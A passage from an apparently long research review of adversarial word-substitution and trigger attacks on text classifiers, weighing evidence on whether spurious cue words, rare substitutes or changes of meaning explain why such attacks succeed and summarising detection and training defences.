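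| p | Average occurrences | Spurious words, by the formula | Spurious words, with the proof's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | fewer than 1 | 60 |
| 0.005 | 50 | 2 | 380 |
| 0.002 | 20 | 130 | 1,300 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 570 | 2,100 |

For rare words, σ² is close to 1/(D × p), where D × p is the word's expected number of occurrences. If a word occurs ten times, moving two occurrences from one label to the other turns an even split into 7 to 3, but with 100 occurrences the split only becomes 52 to 48. More data makes the weights of existing words more accurate, but it also adds new rare words with unreliable weights.

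In the paper's set-up, D is the number of texts, but in its proof, D is the number of words. The examples here use texts, with p as the chance that a text contains the word. (p cannot be a word's share of all words here, because 10,000 words with a share of 0.001 each would add up to 10.) If D counted words instead, 10,000 texts of 20 words each would give D = 200,000. A word with p = 0.001 would then occur about 200 times, and almost no neutral word would pass the threshold. Under either definition, the result depends on how often the word occurs.

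Kuleshov and colleagues also estimate when these accidents are enough to flip a label. Suppose a 20-word text has two words that genuinely indicate the label, with a combined weight of 2, and 18 neutral words with five neutral synonyms each. To flip the label with three swaps, the attacker needs to gain 0.67 from each. The gain from a swap has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 0.45, because the weights of the original word and its synonym both vary. A given synonym gains enough 6.8% of the time, and the best of five does so about 30% of the time. The chance that at least three of the 18 words have a good enough synonym is then about 94%.

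Assuming five synonyms for every word favors the attacker, since words such as "the" don't have that many. The calculation also treats the gains from the five synonyms as independent, although they all depend on the weight of the word being replaced. Still, it shows that many small chance gains can outweigh two informative words that the attacker leaves unchanged. TextFooler does almost the opposite, starting with the words whose deletion changes the prediction most, so the theory doesn't describe how TextFooler succeeds.

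### Does the theory apply to neural networks?

Kuleshov and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks by assuming that adding a spurious word to a text, or substituting it for another word, raises the score of the label it favours by at least γ. In Naive Bayes, adding the word has this effect by construction, but substituting it for another word does so only if the old word did not favour the same label.

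A neural network needn't satisfy either part, because it may not use every cue in its training data, as Ravuru and Srivastava note. Synonyms give another reason to doubt the assumption. A pre-trained network starts with similar vectors for "certainly" and "definitely", so whatever it learns about one partly carries over to the other. Kuleshov and colleagues cite their experiments as evidence that most spurious words influence deep networks, but those experiments measure how often attacks succeed, not whether the substituted words were correlated with the wrong label in the training data.

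Their attack tries every permitted one-word change, keeps the most damaging one and repeats, usually replacing about 10% of the words. They also tried it on DNA. Genes encode proteins in three-letter units called codons. Several codons can stand for the same building block, so the attacker can swap one of these for another without changing the protein. The classifier had to distinguish real mouse coding sequences from copies with half their letters changed at random.

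| Data | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 97.1% → 15.1% | 99.1% → 39.8% | 99.7% → 64.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 88.0% → 44.5% | 94.7% → 33.2% | 94.2% → 34.5% |
| Fake news | 90.7% → 51.0% | 93.1% → 30.0% | 96.0% → 79.6% |
| Mouse genes | 88.5% → 8.7% | 94.6% → 8.9% | 90.8% → 8.0% |

On the three text datasets, random changes lowered accuracy by no more than seven points.

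These results show that the attack works, but they don't fit the theory of chance correlations well. The most successful attacks were on genes, where chance should matter least. The Naive Bayes gene classifier used only 256 features, the possible strings of four letters, and had 100,000 training sequences. Each string probably occurred tens of thousands of times, far too often to pass a threshold of 0.5 by chance. A better explanation is that real genes use some codons more than others, while random changes blur the pattern. That correlation would be real, but an attacker could exploit it just as well as a chance one. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that synonyms can also differ for real reasons, since "awfully" can intensify praise or criticism, and spam may mention dogs more often than cats.

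Another difficulty is that the LSTM was easier to fool than Naive Bayes on two of the three text datasets, even though the theory applies most exactly to Naive Bayes. The altered texts also transferred poorly between models, as TextFooler's did on IMDB. The LSTM still correctly labelled about 81% of the Yelp reviews altered to fool Naive Bayes, although both models had the same accidental correlations to learn. (This may again be partly because the attack stops as soon as the label changes.) Kuleshov and colleagues also propose that the way a network processes word vectors makes it vulnerable. When they trained the gene LSTM to resist small changes to its vectors, its accuracy under attack rose from 8.9% to 33.9%. Chance correlations may therefore contribute to the success of synonym attacks on neural networks, but this work doesn't show how much.

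### Inserting a word and leaving the rest alone

A replacement removes one word and adds another, so its effect is hard to attribute to either. Inserting a word avoids this problem. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for triggers, which are fixed words or short sequences that change a model's prediction when inserted into many texts.

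They searched for triggers with full access to the model. For a one-word trigger on SNLI, the search works like this:

1. Put a placeholder, "the", in front of every hypothesis in a batch.
2. Calculate the loss for the wrong label that the attacker wants. The lower this loss, the closer the model is to giving that label.
3. Find the gradient of the loss with respect to the placeholder's vector, averaged over the batch.
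4. Use the gradient to estimate how much every other word in the vocabulary would lower the loss.
5. Try the 40 most promising words, keep the best, and repeat the process from there.

The estimate in step 4 is

change in loss ≈ (vector of the new word − vector of the current word) · gradient

Suppose "the" has the vector (1, 0), "nobody" has (0, 1) and "dog" has (1, 0.2), and the gradient is (0.5, −2). The estimated change from replacing "the" with "nobody" is (−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −2) = −2.5, and with "dog" it is 0.2 × −2 = −0.4, so "nobody" is the more promising trigger. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers. Because the estimate is approximate, the search tests its best candidates on actual examples.

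On SNLI, inserting "nobody" cut the accuracy of three models on entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less. One of the three had not been used in the search for the word. Another answered "contradiction" for 99.4% of the entailment pairs when "nobody" was inserted. "Sad" and "championship" worked almost as well, but they pushed that model towards "neutral".

The search never counts how often a word occurs with a label, yet most of the triggers it found had high PMI, a measure of how strongly a word and a label are associated. All ten triggers for contradiction were in the top 3% of SNLI's words by PMI with that label. Eight of the ten for neutral were in the top 2%, but only five of the ten for entailment were in the top 5%. Entailment was also the label that triggers rarely produced. On contradiction pairs, even the best triggers lowered average accuracy by only 8 to 19 points. Wallace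 and colleagues suspect that models rely on shared words to predict entailment, and one fixed word can't add overlap with every premise.

They then reversed the experiment by inserting words with the highest PMI for contradiction, rather than triggers found by search, into hypotheses that the premise entailed. One model's accuracy on these pairs fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". This is the most direct evidence in this section, because they chose the words by counting alone. For this model and dataset, a word's correlation with a label was enough to make it useful to an attacker.

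SNLI is a favourable case, however, because its hypotheses are short, its cue words are strong, and the models in the experiment were older and simpler than BERT. Wallace and colleagues got a different result on SQuAD, a test in which a model answers a question by picking out words from a paragraph. They tried to make a model answer "new york" to every "where" question by inserting that phrase with other words around it. The trigger from their search succeeded 46.7% of the time. When they surrounded the phrase with words that had high PMI with "where" questions, the best of 20 attempts succeeded 19.9% of the time, hardly better than the 16.9% for "new york" alone. They conclude that simple associations between words can't fully explain the SQuAD triggers.

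### Triggers from the training data alone

Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, repeated the counting approach on LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on legal text. They fine-tuned the model to detect unfair clauses in online terms of service. They then tried to make it label unfair clauses as fair, as a company might want to do to avoid detection.

They made one trigger from the eight words with the highest local mutual information (LMI) with "fair", and another from the eight with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI). LMI favours common words. They found a third trigger with a gradient search like that of Wallace and colleagues.

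| Eight-word trigger | Examples of its words | Accuracy on unfair clauses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% |
| Highest PMI | berlin, android, organiser | about 76% |
| Highest LMI | information, payment, rights | about 60% |
| Gradient search, ordinary words only | testimony, opposing, testify | 14% |

The LMI trigger shows that an attacker who has only the training data can do some harm. But its 20-point effect is less than a third of the effect of the gradient search, and some of it may occur because inserting any eight unrelated words disrupts a sentence. Xu and colleagues don't report a test with eight random words, which would have measured the effect of this disruption. Many of the words found by gradient search, such as "witness" and "admissible", belong to court proceedings. They are presumably uncommon in terms-of-service documents, so the model's sensitivity to them may come from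 pre-training rather than from cue words in the fine-tuning data.

The weak result for PMI is also relevant to the theory of chance correlations. About 89.5% of the training clauses are fair, so a word that occurs in just five clauses has a 57% chance of appearing only in fair ones. Words like "berlin" and "android" could easily have reached the top of the list by chance. If so, they are the kind of accidental cue that Kuleshov and colleagues describe, yet eight of them together had little effect on LEGAL-BERT. This result covers only one model and one list of words, but it suggests that a fine-tuned network may respond much more to common cue words than to rare ones.

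A test of the same idea on film reviews was less informative. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, made a trigger from the most frequent words in negative reviews, after removing function words and terms such as "film". The resulting trigger, "bad, much, characters", cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 38.1%. "Bad bad bad" cut it to 37.8%, so "much" and "characters" probably contributed little. "Bad" is also relevant to the task, so adding it should make any sensible classifier less confident that a review is positive.

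### Recovering the cues from a model

An attacker may have the model but not its training data. For this case, *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that finds triggers without using real texts. The method first generates artificial texts, starting from "the the the …" and using the gradient to change one word at a time until the model's confidence in a given label is as high as possible. It then searches for a trigger that works on a batch of these texts.

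For a sentiment classifier, the artificial texts are strings of strong words, such as "captivating artistry passion" for positive and "spiritless ill-constructed" for negative. For SNLI, they are gibberish but still lead to effective triggers. Using 400 artificial examples instead of 9,000 real ones, the method again found "nobody", which cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 0.06%. It also found "no", "monkeys" and "zebras", each of which cut the same model's accuracy to below 1%.

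Singla and colleagues also took words directly from the artificial texts and inserted them into real examples. "Nap", from a text written to look like a contradiction, cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 2%. Words from texts written to look like entailment lowered accuracy on contradiction pairs only from 79% to about 70%. This matches the earlier finding that triggers seldom produce "entailment".

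Because the method never sees the training data, any cue words it finds must be ones the model has learned. But the match with PMI is looser than Singla and colleagues suggest. They list words from the artificial SNLI texts with PMI percentiles above 98, but the average percentiles for all words in these texts are between 68 and 71, compared with about 50 for words picked at random. The artificial texts therefore contain many cue words, but also much that PMI doesn't explain.

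### Does the inserted word change the correct label?

One objection to these experiments is that the added words have meanings, so they may change the correct label. Putting "nobody" in front of "a woman is selling bamboo sticks" doesn't produce a proper sentence, but a reader who had to choose a label might well choose contradiction, in which case the model's change of answer would be reasonable. Similarly, "sad" can add a detail that the premise doesn't mention, which would make "neutral" correct.

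Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, studied this problem in fact checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. They attacked a fine-tuned RoBERTa with one-word triggers. They took the three best triggers for each of six possible label changes, and 8 of these 18 were negation words such as "nothing" and "nobody". When they repeated the search and also required the claim to keep its meaning, as scored by a second model, only one of the new 18 was a negation word.

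Requiring the triggers to preserve meaning weakened the attack sharply. On supported claims, RoBERTa's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.938. The original triggers for making it answer "refutes" lowered the score to 0.060 on average. The triggers that had to preserve meaning lowered it only to 0.702, about a quarter as large a drop. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the strongest triggers worked partly by reversing what the claims meant.

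We can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect was legitimate. Requiring the same meaning excluded most of the negation words. This removed the cases where RoBERTa was right to change its answer, along with any cases where it overreacted to a negation word. The similarity score is also automatic, and it may be unreliable for a claim with a stray word at the front.

On SNLI, the best counterexample to the objection is "tv". It doesn't negate anything, and putting it before a hypothesis gives a reader no reason to see a contradiction, yet it lowered accuracy slightly more than "no" did. "Cats" and "zebras" are similar cases. The objection therefore applies to some of the most striking triggers but doesn't explain the general pattern.

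For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem by banning sentiment words from the search. Their trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" still cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. No reader would take those words as criticism, but Wallace and colleagues don't report the words' PMI with the label, so the result doesn't show that correlation caused the drop.

### Choosing synonyms by their link with a label

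An attacker who may only use synonyms has far fewer options, since most hypotheses contain no synonym of "tv". Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, tested whether information about words and labels still helps such an attacker. They built TOKI, a program that checks whether the words behind a prediction are related to the predicted label, and used its output to guide an attack.

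TOKI first runs LIME, an attribution method, on training texts that the model classifies correctly. LIME makes thousands of copies of a text with some words missing, and fits a simple model to estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction. TOKI averages these scores for every word under each label, then uses word vectors to separate words related in meaning to the label's name from the rest.

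The attack ranks the words in a text by gradient and replaces them in that order. If a word is related to the current label, the attack substitutes a similar word with a low average score for that label, which weakens the evidence for the correct answer. If the word is unrelated to the current label, the attack substitutes a similar but equally irrelevant word with a high score for a different label, which adds a spurious cue for a wrong answer.

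Tung and colleagues compared it with A2T, an attack that ranks words in the same way but picks substitutes by meaning alone.

| Dataset | Success rate, TOKI | Success rate, A2T | Words changed, TOKI | Words changed, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 36.2% | 18.7% | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 50.0% | 33.4% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| IMDB film reviews | 80.0% | 65.0% | 7.5 | 9.8 |
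| Emotions | 64.3% | 51.7% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| AG News | 19.2% | 15.1% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Newsgroup posts | 45.8% | 45.6% | 21.1 | 21.1 |

The attack guided by TOKI had a success rate at least as high as A2T's on all 11 datasets in the study, and averaged about eight percentage points higher. In one example, a critic calls the message of the film *Naqoyqatsi* "banal". A2T changed four words without changing the classifier's answer. The attack guided by TOKI changed only "banal" to "insipid", which switched the answer from negative to positive.

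Tung and colleagues call the averaged scores a "correlation" between a word and a label, but the scores measure how much the model relied on the word, not how often the word and the label occur together in the data. The experiment therefore shows that knowing which words a model relies on helps an attacker choose synonyms, but not that counting words would help as much.

The gain may partly reflect a better supply of candidates, because the two attacks also take their substitutes from different lists. Using the same list with and without the scores would separate the effect of the scores from that of the candidates. Some of TOKI's substitutes are also doubtful. In a post about mental health, it replaced "depression" with "stressors", which could change what a human reader sees as the cause of the writer's problems. A2T is also not the strongest attack available. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards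 Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed it to generate examples quickly for use in training.

Tung and colleagues also describe a case in which a model relied on words unrelated to sentiment, but this did not help a synonym attack. A BERT-based classifier correctly labelled an Amazon review as negative, with high confidence. According to LIME, the words that mattered most included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Deleting some of these changed the prediction to positive, although the review still contained "too slow" and "give up". Inserting "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review changed its prediction to negative.

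Yet replacing words with synonyms didn't change the classifier's prediction. An automatic attack from the TextAttack library failed on the negative review. Tung and colleagues then replaced ten of the influential words by hand, changing "through" to "by" and "anything" to "whatsoever", for example, and the classifier still labelled the review negative. Perhaps the substitutes affected the model in much the same way as the original words. This is a single review, but it shows that a classifier can depend on spurious cues and still keep its prediction when those words are replaced.

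## Are cue words the reason synonym attacks succeed?

No study has shown that synonym attacks succeed because models rely on cue words. When a synonym swap flips a prediction, the cause could be the word the attack removed, the word it inserted, or a real change in the text's meaning. Researchers have good evidence about the inserted words and changes of meaning, but very little about whether the removed words were spurious cues.

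### Five explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The attack removes a spurious cue | Replaced words correlate with the label in the training data but have no bearing on the task |
| The attack removes a task-relevant word | Replaced words express the sentiment or name the topic, and readers rely on them too |
| The substitute is too rare for the model to have learned it | Rare substitutes do more harm than common ones |
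| The substitute is a cue for a wrong label | Substitutes correlate with another label in the training data |
| The substitute changes the meaning | Readers change their answer too, and true synonyms seldom work |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same attack. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. RoBERTa classified "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. The PWWS attack, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa then classified the phrase as negative with 56.3% confidence. The attack removed two words of praise, inserted two rare words and changed the meaning, so the example fits at least three explanations.

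### Are the substitutes simply rare?

Rare words could help an attacker because a model may have seen too few examples of them to learn what they mean, and because they are more likely to correlate with a label by chance.

Mozes and colleagues compared the training-set frequencies of replaced words and their substitutes for four attacks on RoBERTa. The random attack picks words at random and gives each a random WordNet synonym. The prioritised attack also picks words at random, but chooses the synonym that lowers the model's confidence most. The genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts and breeds the most damaging ones. The table gives the results for IMDB film reviews, on which RoBERTa started at 93.4% accuracy. (The frequencies are average natural logarithms, so a gap of 2.5 means that substitutes are typically about 12 times rarer.)

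| Attack | Replaced words | Substitutes | Substitutes are rarer by a factor of about | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 67 | 87.3% |
| Prioritised | 7.6 | 3.6 | 55 | 41.5% |
| Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 16 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 12 | 41.0% |

All four attacks replace words with rarer ones, some of which never occur in the training data. But rarity alone can't explain why the attacks succeed. The random attack has the largest gap in frequency between the original words and their substitutes, yet it does the least damage, while PWWS has the smallest gap and does the most. The random and prioritised attacks choose which words to replace in the same way, and their substitutes are about equally rare, but choosing the most damaging synonym instead of a random one lowers accuracy by a further 46 points.

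The frequency gap probably arises because common words make up most of any text, and most of their synonyms in a thesaurus are less common. An attacker would therefore end up with rarer words even without looking for them.

Mozes and colleagues used the gap to build a detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), which works like this:

1. Find the words in a text whose training-set frequency is below a threshold.
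2. Replace each with its most frequent near-synonym, if that is more common than the word itself.
3. Run the classifier on both versions, and flag the text as an attack if confidence in the first answer falls by more than a set amount.

The detector's best F1 score was 91.4%, against the prioritised attack on IMDB. Mozes and colleagues also used that attack to tune the frequency threshold, so this is a favourable case. Against PWWS, the score was 82.3% on IMDB and 74.2% on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. FGWS can also repair texts by replacing words, which raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the IMDB reviews altered by PWWS from 41.0% to 75.4%.

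A detector can work well without showing why attacks succeed. In the romantic comedy example, FGWS changed "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet". This removed two rare words but also restored the praise and the original meaning, so it would have worked under almost any of the explanations. Mozes and colleagues also limited the attacks to substitutes as frequent as the words they replaced. The attacks became much weaker, but the limit also left fewer synonyms to choose from, which would weaken them even if frequency didn't matter.

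Word sequences give somewhat better evidence for the rarity explanation. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) counted how often each word, pair of words and longer sequence in a text occurred in the training data, then averaged the counts over the text. Across six attacks, three models and two datasets, the average fell in 91% of altered texts for single words and in 94% for pairs. Pairs can become rarer even when the substitute is a more common word. In one review, an attack replaced "impressed" with the more common "stunning" (22 occurrences against 6), but the pairs "stunning" formed with its neighbours never occurred in the training data.

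Those percentages aren't compared with a random attack, and random synonym swaps also lower word frequency. A second experiment by Lu and colleagues is more informative. It used random swaps to make two versions of each IMDB test review, one with a lower average word frequency than the original and one with a higher average. A convolutional network was about as confident in the right answer on the higher-frequency versions as on the originals, but less confident on the lower-frequency ones. Rare wording therefore seems to do some harm even when nobody has searched for the most damaging words. However, rarer synonyms may also change the meaning more, and nobody asked readers to check whether they did.

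Some attacks succeed without using rare words. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, counted how often the original words and their substitutes in four attacks on BERT appeared in the training set. On Yelp reviews, the median word that TextFooler replaced appeared 4,240 times, and the median substitute appeared 19 times. For BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from a second BERT, the medians were 4,521 and 3,398. BERT-Attack succeeded on 93.5% of the reviews, slightly more than TextFooler's 90.5%.

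People can also fool a classifier with fairly common words. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed 170 attacks that 43 crowd workers wrote against RoBERTa on IMDB, alongside four automated attacks on the same reviews. They kept only altered reviews whose sentiment other workers judged to be unchanged. In the successful human attacks, substitutes were typically about 1.6 times rarer than the words they replaced, compared with about 12 times for TextFooler.

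For every attack that had both successes and failures, the frequency gap was almost the same in successful and failed attempts. For TextFooler, it was 2.5 in both. If rarity decided whether an attack worked, the successful attempts should have had rarer substitutes. Rarity could still make every text a little easier to attack, while something else determines which attempts succeed.

### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

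If a substitute changes a text's meaning, the classifier's new label may be correct. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a review in which TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then classified the review as negative instead of positive, as most readers would.

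The two judges who rated film reviews altered by TextFooler for Jin and colleagues saw little sign of this problem, scoring their similarity to the originals at 0.91 out of 1 on average. Morris and colleagues object that people will call two passages similar if they differ in only a few words, even when those words matter. They instead asked judges how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic attack averaged 2.70. A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples.

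Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 between the old and new words and to 0.98 between the old and new sentences, and rejected any change the grammar checker flagged. The average rating for preserving meaning rose to about 4 ("agree"), and the attack mostly stopped working.

| Dataset | TextFooler's success rate against BERT | With stricter limits |
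|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Stricter limits also exclude good synonyms, and an attack with fewer options will fail more often, so the lower success rate does not show that the rest of TextFooler's successes were invalid. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. Without it, the success rate on MR went back up to 52.9%.

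A few of the surviving examples are clearly model errors. BERT classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but classified it as positive when "films" replaced "film". "Films" is a common word that means nearly the same thing, so neither rarity nor a change of meaning explains this error. A chance correlation between "films" and praise might explain it, but Morris and colleagues didn't check the word's counts.

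Hauser and colleagues reached a more extreme conclusion, that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed don't preserve meaning. They took 100 word swaps from each of four attacks, showed crowd workers each swap with its surrounding words, and asked how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, that the change preserved the fragment's meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

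| Attack | Average rating | Valid swaps | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is a calculation and not something the workers judged. An attack usually makes several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every swap is. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that make i swaps, then

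share of valid attacks ≈ Σᵢ p(i) × qⁱ

With q = 0.24, an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps has a 5.8% chance, and one with three has a 1.4% chance.

The formula treats all swaps as equally likely to be valid, although some texts must have better synonyms than others. Suppose half of all texts allow valid swaps 48% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 24%, but the share of valid two-swap attacks is 0.5 × 0.48², or 11.5%, twice as high as before. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is if anything too high, partly because readers notice a loss of meaning more easily when several words have changed. These errors have opposite effects on the estimate, and only ratings of whole texts could show which is larger.

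Their standard is also stricter than an attack on a classifier requires. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" in a football report changes the meaning, but the topic is still sport. A classifier that changed its answer to "business" would be wrong, even though the swap would be invalid by their standard.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the source of the bad substitutes. WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but PWWS combines them in one list. In the review "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits the sense of "recommend", while "urge" belongs to another sense ("push for something"). Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps in news stories that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. Only 20% used a synonym for the right sense, while 75% used a synonym for the wrong sense and about 4% used a different form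 of the same word.

Other attacks start from even worse lists. An average list of 30 candidates from the word vectors that TextFooler uses contained 0.2 synonyms for the right sense, 1.0 for a wrong sense and 1.6 other forms of the same word. WordNet did not link the remaining 27 to the original word as synonyms, antonyms or other forms. These counts are from before filtering, but the filters don't help much. Word similarity barely separated right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones, and sentences with an antonym swapped in scored about as high on sentence similarity as sentences with a synonym.

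These figures depend on an automatic tool to identify each word's sense, and such tools make mistakes. WordNet also leaves out many acceptable replacements, so some of the 27 are probably fine. Chiang and Lee didn't have people check them.

Their results also mean that the test by Morris and colleagues could understate BERT's weakness to good synonyms. Word similarity tends to rank other forms of the same word above true synonyms, so a strict similarity limit allows swaps like "film" to "films" but excludes many real synonyms. The 5% to 15% success rates therefore apply only to a narrow set of changes.

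### Would readers change their answer too?

For an attack on a sentiment classifier, whether a reader would still give the text the same label matters more than whether its exact meaning survives. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this with 378 people. Each person saw a mix of original and altered reviews, one at a time, and labelled them as positive or negative. The altered reviews came from nine attacks, and all had fooled a classifier.

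Readers gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. The table uses this difference to estimate how many reviews really changed sentiment, under two assumptions. The first is that each attack either reversed the sentiment or left it as clear as before. The second is that the attack made some reviews unreadable, so readers guessed.

| Attack | Correct label from readers | Share reversed, if none became unreadable | Share unreadable, if none reversed |
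|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 4% | 7% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 18% | 36% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 23% | 46% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 43% | 86% |

So changes of meaning explain few of TextFooler's successes on reviews, but perhaps most of BAE's. The estimate for TextFooler is rough because it is based on about 210 judgements, and the difference from the original reviews was not statistically significant. The readers' 55.4% for BAE is also far below the figure of about 84% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's own test.

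This reconciles most of the ratings for TextFooler. Its swaps often change the meaning of a phrase, as both Morris et al. and Hauser et al. found, but a reader can usually still tell the sentiment from the rest of the review. The classifier gets the sentiment wrong, so the fault is real even when the synonyms are bad. This reasoning doesn't apply to NLI, where a single swap can easily change the correct label.

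Mozes and colleagues found slight evidence that loss of meaning helps an attack even when the sentiment stays the same. In the human attacks, the average distance in meaning between a word and its substitute was 0.52 for successes and 0.44 for failures. For TextFooler, it was 0.58 for successes and 0.53 for failures. The frequency gap between the words didn't show a similar difference between successes and failures.

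### What training on swapped words shows

If a model fails because it has never learned the substitutes, showing it more of them should help. Hauser and colleagues tested this by adding altered copies of the training texts, a simple form of data augmentation. For each batch of texts, they found the 40% of words with the most influence on the loss, ignoring stop words, and replaced them with random words of similar meaning. They favoured less similar substitutes because the attacks do too. The copies kept their original labels.

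TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on news topics and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp, while accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within 0.3 points. Hauser and colleagues then added a second step, in which the system makes eight copies of each incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each copy at random (again ignoring stop words), and adds up the model's outputs. This cut TextFooler's success rate to about 4% on both datasets. But they applied the second step to texts that TextFooler had already altered, so an attacker who could query the whole system might do better.

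Lu and colleagues built their training examples from frequency alone. Their method represents a word as a mixture of its synonyms and shifts the mixture towards synonyms that form rare pairs with the neighbouring words. This training raised accuracy under attack on IMDB from 10.7% to 69.3%, averaged over three models and three attacks. The usual method, which shifts the mixture towards the synonyms that most increase the model's loss, reached 68.2%. On news topics, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 85.5% with the frequency method and to 86.1% with the usual method.

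These gains fit the idea that models handle unfamiliar wording badly, but they also fit the cue-word explanations. Training on "odoriferous" and "sweet" under the same labels makes "odoriferous" more familiar. It also removes any difference in how strongly the two words predict a label, and an attacker would exploit that difference. Lu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include random mixtures, so it's unclear how much the choice of rare pairs contributed.

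### Are the replaced words cues?

In the study of human attacks, Mozes and colleagues checked whether the replaced words were on a standard list of words that express sentiment. The share on the list ranged from 16% for BAE to 23% for the human attackers. It did not differ significantly between successful and failed attacks.

This doesn't show that about 80% of replaced words are spurious cues. A fixed list of sentiment words can miss criticism that depends on context, such as calling a film "long". Many of the other replaced words may have had no effect on the prediction, because attacks on long reviews replace many words. Mozes and colleagues also don't report what share of the words in an ordinary review are on the list. The attacks favour sentiment words only if that share is lower than the roughly 20% found among replaced words.

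The researchers also found that human attacks were more likely to succeed when they replaced words with higher importance scores. The correlation was 0.26, so importance accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in success (0.26² ≈ 0.07). The researchers had highlighted the important words for the workers. Like TextFooler's ablation, the correlation can't show whether these words were spurious cues or good evidence for the right answer.

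In an appendix, Hauser and colleagues come closer to measuring cues. For each word, they found the label under which its relative frequency in the training data was highest. The table shows how often that label was the text's correct label.

| Attack | News topics: replaced words | News topics: substitutes | Yelp: replaced words | Yelp: substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67% | 25% | 73% | 45% |
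| PWWS | 60% | 16% | 75% | 34% |
| BERT-Attack | 66% | 23% | 75% | 36% |
| BAE | 53% | 9% | 76% | 42% |

Words with no connection to the correct label would match it about 25% of the time for the four news topics and 50% for the two Yelp labels. The words that the attacks replace match it much more often than that, and most of the substitutes match it less often. The attacks therefore tend to replace words associated with the correct label with words associated with other labels.

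The results for replaced words are weaker evidence than they look. Any word in a sports story is more likely than chance to be one that is typical of sports stories, and Hauser and colleagues give no figure for the words that the attacks left alone, for comparison. They also count a word that leans slightly towards a label the same as one that leans strongly. The low figures for substitutes could partly come from words that never occur in the training data and so can't match any label. BERT-Attack avoids this problem because its substitutes are common, and about 64% of them on Yelp still lean towards the wrong label. But few of its swaps preserve meaning, and replacing praise with criticism would also produce substitutes that lean towards the wrong label.

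An experiment by Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, is the nearest thing to a direct test. They built an attack that chooses its swaps only by counting words in the training data. For a text with correct label z, the priority of replacing word w with its synonym v is

[PMI(w, z) − PMI(v, z)] + Σ [PMI(v, z′) − PMI(w, z′)], summed over every other label z′

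The first part is large when the old word is a better cue for the correct label than the new one, and the second is large when the new word is a better cue for a wrong label. The attack replaces words in order of priority, without querying the model, until it has changed 30% of the words in the text.

| Model and dataset | PMI alone | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, film reviews | 87.3% | 95.2% | 97.4% |
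| BERT, film reviews | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |
| LSTM, news topics | 45.1% | 64.1% | 80.7% |
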